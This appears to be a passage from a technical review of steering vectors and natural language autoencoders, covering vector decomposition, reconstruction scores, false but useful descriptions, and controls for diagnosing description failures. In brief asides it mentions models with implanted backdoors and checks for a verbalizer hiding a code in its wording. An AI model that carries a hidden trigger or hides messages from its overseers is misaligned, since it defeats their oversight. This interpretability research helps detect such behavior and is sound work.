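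But the projections can't establish the real weights. With the same invented vector, a text with 4 units of dread and 8 of evil also has a projection of 8. Each activation in this model has 3,584 dimensions, and a projection reduces them to one number, so two texts can match on it while differing in almost every other way. One reader of the study raised this doubt. The experimenters also used one detailed prompt for the dreadful answers but five much less detailed ones for the original evil answers, and they warn against ranking the two by projection.

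Another reader suspected that the dread came from the training examples. A model told to be evil may imitate a theatrical villain, though evil people mostly talk like everyone else. The negative examples would do little to cancel that theatrical style. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that when the same recipe is used for sycophancy and hallucination, the negative prompt only asks the model to be helpful. The theatrical style is a plausible source of the dread, but it doesn't explain why the word trained directly on the villainous answers came out as plain evil. If the dread was already in those answers, steering must have made it more prominent.

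A model's descriptions of trained words are also unreliable. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about the word trained to produce "like", it mostly described the embedding that training had started from. "Dread" has some independent support, since dreadful text lies along the vector. But the experimenters report no plug-in score for the full description, in which evil had a minor role. The score of 18.71 is no substitute, because it comes from a prompt that excluded evil.

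The study also used only one small model, although the experimenters varied the random seed, the trait and the steering strength. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's hallucination and sycophancy vectors on the same model and two others. They added a vector while fine-tuning the model on examples of the trait, then removed it before testing. This procedure is meant to stop the model from learning the trait. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the hallucination vector at full strength changed refusals much more than hallucination. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, while the hallucination score was still 77.3 percent.

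But this doesn't clearly show that the vector contains a refusal direction, because fine-tuning on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened refusals, and the vector may only have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues found the unexpected effect only because they measured refusals as well as hallucination. *SteeringControl* (2025) routinely tests steering methods for side effects on other behaviors.

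Vectors with different labels can also have the same effect. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for general roles changed sycophancy about as well as vectors built for that purpose.

### Splitting a vector into parts

If researchers already know which directions a vector might contain, they can estimate the weights by least squares. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) puts the candidate directions into a matrix D and finds the weights a that minimize

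(v − Da)ᵀG(v − Da) + ε‖a‖²

G sets how much errors in each direction count, and ε discourages large weights. If all errors count equally and ε is zero, the method recovers the weights 0.8 and 0.6 for the vector above. If D contains only f₁, the method leaves a remainder of 0.6f₂. A large remainder suggests that D is incomplete, but the method doesn't provide a name for what is missing.

Hiramatsu and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need a list of candidates. It has five steps:

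1. Run the positive and negative responses through the model and record the activation at every response token.
2. Match each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch, and subtract. Similar activations often come from similar words, so the difference mostly reflects the context.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 16 directions and rebuilds each difference from about four of them, using only positive weights.
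4. Steer the model with each direction and have a language model name the change in its answers.
5. Keep the directions whose names fit the positive examples and correctly predict the effect on new questions, and drop duplicates.

They applied this to vectors for biomedical text and for unsafe responses. The biomedical vector at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct split into four parts: cell signaling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

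Hiramatsu and colleagues tested whether the parts were purer than the whole vector by steering with each on 128 instructions. A judge named the most prominent new concept in each answer, and the team measured how similar those names were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Vector | Model and layer | Whole vector | Average of parts | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 4 |
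| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 4 |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 2 |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 7 |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 6 |
| Unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 4 |

The parts were more consistent than the whole vector in seven of the eight cases. In the exception, the whole vector was almost entirely about cyberattacks, so there was less to separate. The unsafe vectors also contained parts for refusing requests, so a vector can include a part that opposes the behavior it is labeled with.

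With the whole biomedical vector at layer 20 of Qwen, the judge's most common name, "mouse model", appeared 4 times in 128 answers, and most names appeared once. A describer that saw only a few of these answers could give a different description each time, each true of the answers it saw, so descriptions that change with the prompt are not always guesses.

Some of the improvement comes from the filter in step 5, which favors directions with consistent effects. When Hiramatsu and colleagues applied the filter to 16 randomly chosen differences instead, those that passed beat the whole vector in five of the seven cases where any passed. But only 13 random differences passed across all eight cases, compared with 36 directions from the autoencoder.

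The number of parts also depends on the settings. For the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, it rose from 7 to 33 as the autoencoder grew from 16 directions to 128. A different random seed gave similar but not identical parts, and singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, gave comparably consistent parts with different meanings. Hiramatsu and colleagues accept that their split isn't unique. It accounts for most of the vector, since the autoencoder rebuilt the whole vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, but the reconstruction needed some directions that the filter had rejected. "Biomedical research" is also a good short name for all four biomedical parts together, so whether that vector is four things or one depends on how much detail the description needs.

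Other methods try to remove unwanted parts of a vector without naming them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, ran the examples through an existing sparse autoencoder, kept only the features that differed most between the positive and negative sets, and computed the vector from activations rebuilt with those features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the steering success rate for five of six concepts. The rate for sycophancy rose from 16 to 26 percent, a gain of five answers on 50 test prompts, while the rate for refusal, the sixth concept, fell from 34 to 32 percent.

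This filter removes features irrelevant to the contrast, but it can't remove one that always accompanies the target. If every evil example is also dreadful, the dread features will differ strongly between the sets, and the filter will keep them. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reduced the cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071 without any topic labels. It filters out variation that the two sets share, so it would probably also keep a trait found in every positive example and no negative one.

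### Behaviors without a single direction

Some steering vectors are hard to describe because the differences they are built from point in different directions. Suppose each pair of examples gives a difference of length 1, and the average cosine between two differences is c. With many pairs, the steering vector, which is the mean of these differences, has a length of about √c, and its average cosine with the individual differences is also about √c. If c is 0.81, that average cosine is 0.9 and the vector represents its examples well, but if c is 0.04, it is only 0.2 and few of the differences point close to the vector's direction.

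In tests of 36 behaviors in Llama2-7B chat, Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions. For the least reliable behaviors, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations formed separate clusters along the vector. On the worst dataset, steering made the named behavior less likely for half of the test questions, and no short description of the behavior could be true for both halves.

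More examples don't necessarily help. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 for most behaviors, with a cosine above 0.95. An average can be stable even when the things being averaged have little in common. The thesis concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviors.

Vectors for the same behavior can also point in very different directions. Braun and colleagues made vectors from the same questions in seven prompt formats, with or without instructions and worked examples. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well. A model that describes vectors based on their direction might describe two of these quite differently, and both descriptions could be correct.

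Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread of positive activations + spread of negative activations)

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the strength of the steering effect. To find out why, the researchers built artificial activations from one known target direction and many other features. The ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched the target, with a rank correlation of 0.91. It depended much less on how many other features were active, with a correlation of −0.33.

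In that simulation, however, the other features varied in the same way in both sets, so they tended to average out. A feature like dread would not average out if it occurs in nearly every evil example and few normal ones. It would make the two sets easier to separate and could raise the ratio.

Mixtures can therefore arise in two ways, and checking how well the differences agree with the vector detects only one. If half of the examples are evil and the other half dreadful, each difference has a cosine of about 0.71 with the vector. If every example is equally evil and dreadful, the cosine is 1. The two vectors point in the same direction, so a describer that receives only the vector can't determine which set of examples it came from.

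### A mixture or an unfamiliar concept?

A vector whose description lists several things may still represent a single concept that people have no word for and can only describe by listing familiar parts.

The arithmetic can't settle this, because any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. Take two new directions at right angles, g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. Then

0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂ ≈ 0.99g₁ + 0.14g₂

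The vector is clearly a mixture of f₁ and f₂, but g₁ alone accounts for 98 percent of its squared length. If f₁ represents dread and f₂ represents evil, g₁ might represent the theatrical villain, a single character who always combines the two.

A better test is to steer each part separately. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, made vectors for three behaviors in Qwen3-30B-Instruct: repeating a user's false claim despite being able to answer correctly, agreeing with a true claim, and flattering the user. Steering with each vector strongly changed its own behavior and had little effect on the other two. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. A "sycophancy" vector made from answers that both flatter users and repeat their false claims would therefore combine two separable behaviors in these models.

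The result also depends on the layer. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost the same, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine was 0.07. A vector for agreement could therefore be a single direction early in the model and a mixture of two directions later.

*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes that several kinds of sycophancy can be described as combinations of personality traits. In one, low fairness turns agreement into strategic flattery. Such a description may be useful even if the model doesn't build sycophancy out of these traits. To show that it does, researchers would need stronger evidence from steering, in which they add or remove one trait and find that the others don't change.

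The synonyms for the sycophancy word show that a single concept can look like several. "Crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels" suggest warmth, infatuation and perhaps some worry about being liked back. A reader of the study pointed out that English has a word for this combination, "limerence". Someone who didn't know the word would have to list the parts, and might conclude that the vector was a mix of concepts.

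When a description fails because the vector is a mixture, adding the missing effect should help, and so should splitting the vector and describing each part. If the vector stands for one unfamiliar concept, a longer list may still miss how the parts go together. For example, a model told to be cruel and gloomy might alternate between the two without ever sounding like the villain. The experimenters showed that prompts can separate dread from evil in Qwen's writing, but they did not steer with the two parts separately, so the "evil" vector could still be either a mixture or a single concept of a villain.

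## A correct description that leaves out too much

Hiramatsu and colleagues split one vector into four parts. "Biomedical research" describes the vector correctly, but nobody could guess from that description that one of the parts concerns cell signaling. A correct description can leave out too much in this way even if the vector has only one effect.

### True of too many vectors

For any description t, let F(t) be the set of vectors it fits, meaning that everything in t is true of their effects on the model. A description of a vector v is coarse if

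v is in F(t), but F(t) also contains many vectors whose effects differ from v's by more than ε

where ε is the tolerance, as in the definition of an ineffable target.

A steering vector might make a model write in the style of a patent claim. By convention, a patent claim is a single sentence, however long, that lists the parts of an invention after the word "comprising". Four descriptions of this vector show what counts as coarse and what does not.

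| Description | True of this vector? | Other vectors it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Affects the model's answers" | Yes | All that have any effect |
| "Writes formally" | Yes | Many, such as those for contracts or diplomatic letters |
| "Writes like a will" | No | Few |
| "Writes like a patent claim" | Yes | Few |

The first description is true of any working vector, so it conveys no information. Many of the generic answers that activation oracles give are almost as uninformative. "Writes formally" conveys some information, because it would be false of a vector that makes a model write like a pirate. But it is coarse, because a model instructed to write formally will probably produce polite, complete sentences rather than patent claims. "Writes like a will" is more specific than "writes formally", but it is wrong.

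How much of the gap a description closes depends on what the judge rates. If the judge rates only formality, "writes formally" may close the whole gap. If the judge rates resemblance to a patent claim, it may close very little. A longer description is not necessarily more precise. Longer descriptions usually did better than single synonyms in the experiments with trained words, but here a whole paragraph about courtesy and correct grammar would still be less precise than the five words "writes like a patent claim".

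Coarse descriptions and mixed vectors can overlap. If a researcher can steer toward formality and toward lists of parts separately, the vector is mixed, and "writes formally" describes one of its effects. If the two effects always occur together, the description is only coarse.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers can measure what a description leaves out by turning it back into a vector and comparing that vector with the original. A natural language autoencoder does this with two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor receives only the description and estimates the activation. It has only the model's layers up to and including the one the activations come from, and a learned linear map turns its state at the last token into the estimate.

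Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both halves on summaries. They give Claude Opus 4.5 a text that stops at a random point and ask for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Then the main training repeats these steps:

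1. Collect a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an estimate ĥ.
4. Reward the verbalizer with −‖h − ĥ‖², so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to make the same error smaller.

No step compares the words with the text the activation came from. The summaries and a penalty for drifting from the initial style keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

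The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report about 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. An FVE of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. Because the formula squares the distances, the remaining error is typically √0.25, or half, as long as the distance between an activation and the average one.

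### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claims their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made about ordinary texts. About 64 percent of the claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about finer details. The false claims were usually still related to the text. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might name a king of that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

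They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong king can still indicate the right dynasty, which may be why the reconstructor makes some use of it. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether any particular claim is true.

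Compressing a description of an activation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only a little. The loss from compression must therefore come mainly from content that the short version leaves out.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A language model that saw only an autoencoder's description answered questions about the source text and picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another model checked every claim in the description against the text.

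| Model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Descriptions can be this useful even when most of their claims are unsupported, because a false detail often conveys something more general that is true. One text in the study explained that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the text reveals someone's real name. Removing the invented details would leave a true but coarse description.

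Lek and colleagues also tested whether descriptions contain more than the gist. They compared the description of a text with that of a nearly identical text for which the same question has a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If both descriptions mention only a loan of a book, neither tells a reader who lent it. Early in training, the right description typically made the correct answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the other text's description did. Within a few hundred updates, the ratio rose to between 3 and 11. The same test would suit steering vectors. A description of the patent vector would pass if a reader could use it to tell that vector from one for contracts.

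### Fewer false claims, vaguer words

Removing false details during training can make the descriptions less specific. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers trained an autoencoder for Qwen3-8B, using Claude Opus 4.8 to reward accurate claims and penalize false ones. They told Opus to give almost no credit for true but uninformative statements. False claims still became rarer, but apparently because the descriptions became vaguer and more hedged.

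One test text announced a Korean language program's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The autoencoder trained for accuracy described an event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting". This description is correct, but it would also fit thousands of other announcements.

The researchers trained for 500 rounds without the accuracy reward, then for a final 50 with it. Claims became more accurate and the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6, but the autoencoder named injected steering concepts less often. The judge had compared claims with the text, which doesn't contain the injected concept, so the verbalizer may have learned to leave out anything absent from the text.

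A description can also leave out a detail because it does little to improve reconstruction. In the same study, descriptions became less informative about a book's historical period as training went on, even though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that information more useful for reconstruction displaced the historical detail. A description of a steering vector could omit something important in this way, because a small component of the vector can have a large effect on behavior.

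Some information in an activation may be hard to put into words, even for a perfect verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this as one reason their Opus 4.6 autoencoder improved only from 83 to 86 percent during training on a test with questions about the source text. They also suggest that the activation may have lacked the information or that the test may have been noisy. Similarly, they say a model with an implanted backdoor may be unable to express in words what triggers it. If the limit is in what words can express, a coarse description could be the best one available, because words would exist for the general kind of effect but not for the rest. They call this concern speculative, and it had not been an obstacle in their own audits.

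### Measuring what each line adds

If a description lists the most important information first, researchers can cut it off after each line and see how much of the vector the reconstructor recovers. The post *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* calls such a text a "multiscale" view of the activation, with the coarsest information first and the finest last.

*NLA v3*, an online demonstration for Qwen2.5-7B, puts this into practice. Its developers trained the verbalizer by cutting its descriptions off at a random length between 1 and 120 tokens. A verbalizer that might lose everything after the first few words does best by putting the most useful ones first. The demonstration shows the FVE after each line, so the contribution of line k is

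gain(k) = FVE(first k lines) − FVE(first k − 1 lines)

For the patent vector, suppose "formal register" recovers 0.40, adding "legal drafting" brings the total to 0.55, "claims for an invention" to 0.68, and "one long sentence" to 0.70. The first phrase is coarse, but it accounts for more than half of the total. The last phrase adds only 0.02, even though text split into several sentences would get the style visibly wrong.

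The demonstration also lets users steer an activation toward sycophancy, neuroticism or the color yellow before the verbalizer describes it. According to its developers, the trait typically enters the list at a relative strength of about 0.3 and reaches the first line by about 1. So at a strength of 0.5, a one-line description might omit a trait that the verbalizer detected but listed below something else.

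Ordinary autoencoders order their text differently. In *some observations about nla explanations*, removing the first two paragraphs of a description did little harm to reconstruction, while removing the final one did much more. The final paragraph usually concerns the last token of the text. A steering vector that averages over many tokens has no last token, so an autoencoder's FVE on ordinary activations may be a poor predictor of how well it would rebuild a steering vector.

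A line with no gain can still be informative. If all activations have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Take "changes how polite the answers are". It fits a vector for more politeness and the opposite vector for less, and these average to zero. The description rules out nearly every other direction, but the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, so the description earns no reward.

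Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy might show that the vector concerns either more politeness or more humor, and the reconstructor could then use the description to tell which. In three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness with a smaller increase in false claims.

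### Describing what is left over

The residual method uses the reconstructor to find what a description has missed. Let R(t) be the vector that the reconstructor produces from text t. A researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Have the verbalizer describe the steering vector v, which gives t.
2. Rebuild a direction from the description: d = R(t) − R(neutral text).
3. Subtract as much of that direction as v contains: e = v − (v·d / ‖d‖²) d.
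4. Have the verbalizer describe the remainder e, and repeat if necessary.

If v has length 1 and its cosine with d is 0.8, the remainder has length 0.6. For the patent vector, the first description might be "formal" and the second "lists the parts of an invention". Together they would be much more specific than either alone.

Step 2 needs the neutral text because the reconstructor produces whole activations, including the shared part that a steering vector lacks. Without the neutral text, subtracting R(t) would put much of that shared part into the remainder with its sign reversed, and the verbalizer might describe the shared part instead.

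Nobody seems to have published a test of this procedure on steering vectors. *VERS* (2026) uses the middle step for another purpose, steering Qwen3-1.7B with edited descriptions, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed a rhyme.

The closest evidence on what descriptions leave out comes from Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who described differences between original and fine-tuned models. For models with a secret word, the descriptions mostly named the word and mentioned secrecy at different token positions. The researchers suggest that the stronger concept leaves no room for the other in a short description. When they trained the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder to name such words, it did so 26.4 percentage points more often on new models, but its mentions of secrecy fell by 9 points. Subtracting the stronger concept before generating a description might reveal the weaker one.

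The descriptions were also too coarse when an auditing model used them to investigate models fine-tuned on harmful advice. Most opened with a genre label such as "Blog-style article tone" and mentioned the subject only in passing, if at all. The auditor mistook the genre labels for the main finding. Its average grade was 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.18 when it used an activation oracle. The residual method could in principle subtract the genre and describe what remains.

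The remainder contains the reconstructor's errors as well as the description's omissions. The newsletter iter.ca reports an attempt to steer a model by adding a sentence about liking yellow to every paragraph of its autoencoder descriptions, but the rebuilt activations did not make the model like yellow more. If a reconstructor fails to use a true sentence in this way, that sentence's content stays in the remainder, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the description left it out. Rebuilding from several paraphrases would show how much of the remainder depends on the wording.

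The verbalizer also rescales every input to a standard length, so it will describe a remainder of length 0.05 as readily as one of length 0.6. Researchers would need to stop once the remainder is no longer than reconstruction errors alone would produce. Descriptions also vary at random. The newsletter's writer asked a language model to compare autoencoder descriptions from two nearby layers and got mostly spurious differences, because each description happened to mention slightly different things.

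### Good reconstruction from false words

All these measurements are based on the assumption that a description is good if it rebuilds the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) reject this assumption in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activation. Such a text can still be wrong about what the activation does.

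Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrasing test answers only part of this objection. If the verbalizer had hidden a code in its choice of words, translating the text into French should have destroyed the code and lowered the FVE, but the FVE barely fell. Translation leaves false claims in place, however. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how far reconstruction drops when researchers reverse a claim, and its examples include wording that is false but that reconstruction depends on.

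Lek and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the summaries used for the initial training. For one, Claude wrote its best guesses as usual. For the other, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but entirely false. When the text was about Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude described a craft from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude then judged each autoencoder's claims about 1,000 new texts.

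| Initial summaries | Plausible claims, start of main training | Plausible claims, end | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The second autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99 percent of its claims were implausible. Training for reconstruction also made the first autoencoder's claims less truthful. Similarly, Lek and colleagues found that a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with FVE in three open models. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, however, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

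Training did remove some false content. In another version of the experiment, every initial summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer dropped this sentence within 100 rounds. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help tell them apart, and it uses up space in a description of limited length. False statements that vary with the text can help distinguish activations, and training doesn't penalize the ones that do.

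The result is less damaging than the 99 percent figure makes it seem. Claude's false summaries still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a lot for reconstruction. When the researchers trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of ordinary summaries, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false descriptions also tended to keep the theme. For a text about combining squats with manual resistance, the second autoencoder described a book on exercise design for rehabilitation, which was right about exercise but wrong about the book. Some of the score may therefore have come from a few true, coarse cues among the false details. The experiment also used one small model and less training data than usual.

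Descriptions with an FVE of 0.68 could still mislead any reader about the details. Plug-in evaluation is less likely to reward such descriptions, because the unsteered model was not trained with the verbalizer. A reconstructor could learn that "Portuguese fishing villages" stands for textile art, but an ordinary model with that phrase in its prompt will write about fishing.

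## Controls that tell the five readings apart

A plug-in score of 20 percent could mean that the right words don't exist, that the describer missed them, or that the vector has a second effect the description leaves out. To find the cause, researchers can change one part of the experiment, such as the describer or the vector, and see whether the description improves.

The table lists nine of these controls and what each reading predicts for them. "Good" means the description closes 80 to 120 percent of the gap. The entries are tendencies, and a vector with two problems can fit two columns.

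| Control | Ineffable | Weak describer | Off-distribution | Mixed | Coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vectors, same strength and layer | Good | Poor | Poor if strength is the problem, good if only the target's direction is unusual | Good | Good |
| Random directions or no vector | Answers differ from the target's | Answers resemble the target's | Random directions fail in similar ways | Answers differ | Answers differ somewhat |
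| Stronger describer | Still poor | Good | Still poor if its training covered the same range | May name another effect | More specific |
| Choosing among descriptions | No option works as an instruction | Better than writing, unless it extracts nothing | Near chance | Choices split between effects | Picks the specific option if there is one |
| Sweep over strength | Poor throughout | Poor throughout | Better at low strength | Different effects at different strengths | Little change |
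| Describing the parts | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good together | Some gain |
| Adding detail | Gains stop early | Added details are wrong | Added details are wrong | Jump when the missing effect appears | Steady gains |
| Prompt search | Finds nothing | Finds a good text | Finds a good text | Finds a text with both effects | Finds a more specific text |
| Trained word | May work | Works | Works if the steered text is coherent | Works | Works |

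### Known vectors

A describer that fails on the target vector may fail on all vectors. A researcher can check this by testing it on vectors with known effects, made by the same method and added at the same layer and relative strength as the target. If it describes those well, it is probably not too weak. If it fails on them too, its failure on the target is little evidence about the target.

The known vectors must work, so the researcher should screen them first. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used the same question to screen its vectors and, later, to judge the descriptions: is this text noticeably about the concept?

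Matching the layer means choosing both where to add the vector and where the describer reads. The same researchers added vectors at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, because steering was most coherent and effective there, but their autoencoder had been trained on layer 24. It named the concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24. Someone who tested only layer 24 might have blamed the vectors or the describer's ability when the reading layer was part of the problem. Activation oracles are also sensitive to the reading layer. When Bauer and colleagues compared layers, their oracle did best at layer 22, about 62 percent of the way through the model.

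Strength is harder to match because two vectors of equal length can have very different effects. A researcher can match r first, then check that the known vectors change the model's answers about as much as the target does.

Testing a describer on a few dozen known vectors would give a fairer estimate than testing it on one, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. Gemma 3 27B always detected "garlic" and never "silk" at the same strength, so someone who tested only "garlic" would overrate the describer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a simple linear model could predict 44.4 percent of the variation in detection between concepts from the vectors alone. The known vectors should also include the same kind of target as the unknown one, since success on nouns doesn't show that a describer can handle a writing style.

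If strong steering is the problem, the model should also fail to describe the known vectors. It may still describe them correctly if the target vector merely points in an unusual direction, so this control doesn't rule out that version of the off-distribution reading.

### Random directions and no vector

A describer can write a confident paragraph even when there is nothing to describe. When no vector is added, its answer can come only from the question and its general knowledge, which is why researchers also run oracles without activations. Adding a random direction of the same length as the target vector, at the same layer, shows how the describer responds to an equally large change with no intended content. If its answers in these two conditions resemble its answer for the target, we learn little about the target from the description.

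Without a baseline of trials with no injection, a model that reports injections more often can seem better at detecting them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found in *Latent Introspection* (2026) that giving a Qwen model accurate information about introspection greatly raised its detection rate. But when they gave Llama-3.3-70B a document in favor of introspection, false alarms on trials without an injection rose to 97 percent, and accuracy fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

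Yes-or-no questions also need a baseline of unrelated questions, because a model may be biased toward answering yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes all the apparent success in its detection test to this bias.

One experimenter used a random-direction control to test whether one model's autoencoder can describe another model's features. They took 45 sparse-autoencoder features for subjects such as war, music and cooking from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, and used a linear map fitted on 1,000 sentences to translate the features' directions into the activation space of layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B. The Gemma autoencoder described the translated directions, and the Qwen autoencoder described the originals.

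Descriptions from these autoencoders share a format, so any two look somewhat alike. The experimenter corrected for this with

lift = similarity to the Qwen description of the same feature − average similarity to the Qwen descriptions of the other features

The mean lift was 0.163, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.118 to 0.207. In a second condition, the experimenter first mixed Gemma's average activation into each direction, which restores some of the shared part that such directions lack. The lift was then 0.209, with an interval from 0.161 to 0.257. The two intervals overlap, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Adding the average activation is a simple test for an unfamiliar direction. If it improves the description, the missing shared part was probably contributing to the failure.

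The 0.21 lift comes from comparing each description with those of other real features, not with those of random directions, as the experimenter's summary says. The lift shows that the Gemma descriptions contain information about the particular feature, but not how often the autoencoder would produce an equally plausible subject for a random direction. A positive lift also doesn't mean that a description is accurate, since one feature labeled "food and recipes" was translated as mushroom preparation.

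Random directions are also easy to tell apart from steering vectors, which come from real activations. A stricter baseline would be a difference-in-means vector computed from the same texts with the positive and negative labels shuffled, then rescaled to the target's length. This vector would not reflect any consistent contrast between the texts.

### A stronger describer

If a second describer produces a good description from the same vector, the vector can be described in words and the first describer failed to do it. The second describer should be one that does better on the known-vector test, since a larger model is not necessarily better at reading activations.

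If the stronger describer also fails, the conclusion depends on how similar the two describers are. Two oracles trained on the same questions may miss the same things, and two describers trained only on whole activations may both describe a difference vector poorly. A describer that works differently is a better check. For example, an oracle could be paired with an autoencoder or with a person who reads a hundred steered answers.

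A later version of the same describer is sometimes already available. In twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that autoencoders improved at naming steering concepts for most of the training, but their ability to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem peaked early and then declined.

The paper gives three reasons why information may be missing from a description. The activations may not contain it, training may not reward the describer for mentioning it, or the describer may not have learned to report it yet. More training can help only with the last. A probe can help identify the first case, although a steering vector that changes the model's behavior must contain something the later layers can use.

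A stronger describer may also be better at guessing. Li and colleagues showed that a describer can answer from its own knowledge, so a better description is evidence that the describer is reading the vector only if the description disappears when the researcher removes the vector.

### Choosing among descriptions

Recognizing a description is easier than writing one. In this control, the describer receives several candidates and picks the one that fits the vector. The candidates could include the vector's label, a summary of the steered answers by someone who has read them, descriptions of other vectors, and "none of these". The researcher shuffles the order, repeats the question, and tests the chosen description with plug-in evaluation.

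A describer that picks the right description from a list but writes a poor one itself has extracted some information and failed to express it. If it keeps switching between two candidates that each reproduce part of the behavior, the vector may be mixed. A coarse describer should pick "writes like a patent claim" over "writes formally" when the list includes both.

Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute tried both formats in *Machinic Psychopharmacology* (2026). They made 40 vectors for states such as "anxious", "focused" and "caffeine". They steered Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B with one vector during a short exchange, switched steering off and asked the model to choose among ten names with descriptions. In a control condition, they also removed the trace of steering from the model's memory of the exchange, and its performance was around the 10 percent expected by chance. With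 the trace intact and an essay about introspection in the prompt, the probability of the correct option was 14.3 percentage points higher in the 32B model and 8.2 points higher in the 8B model.

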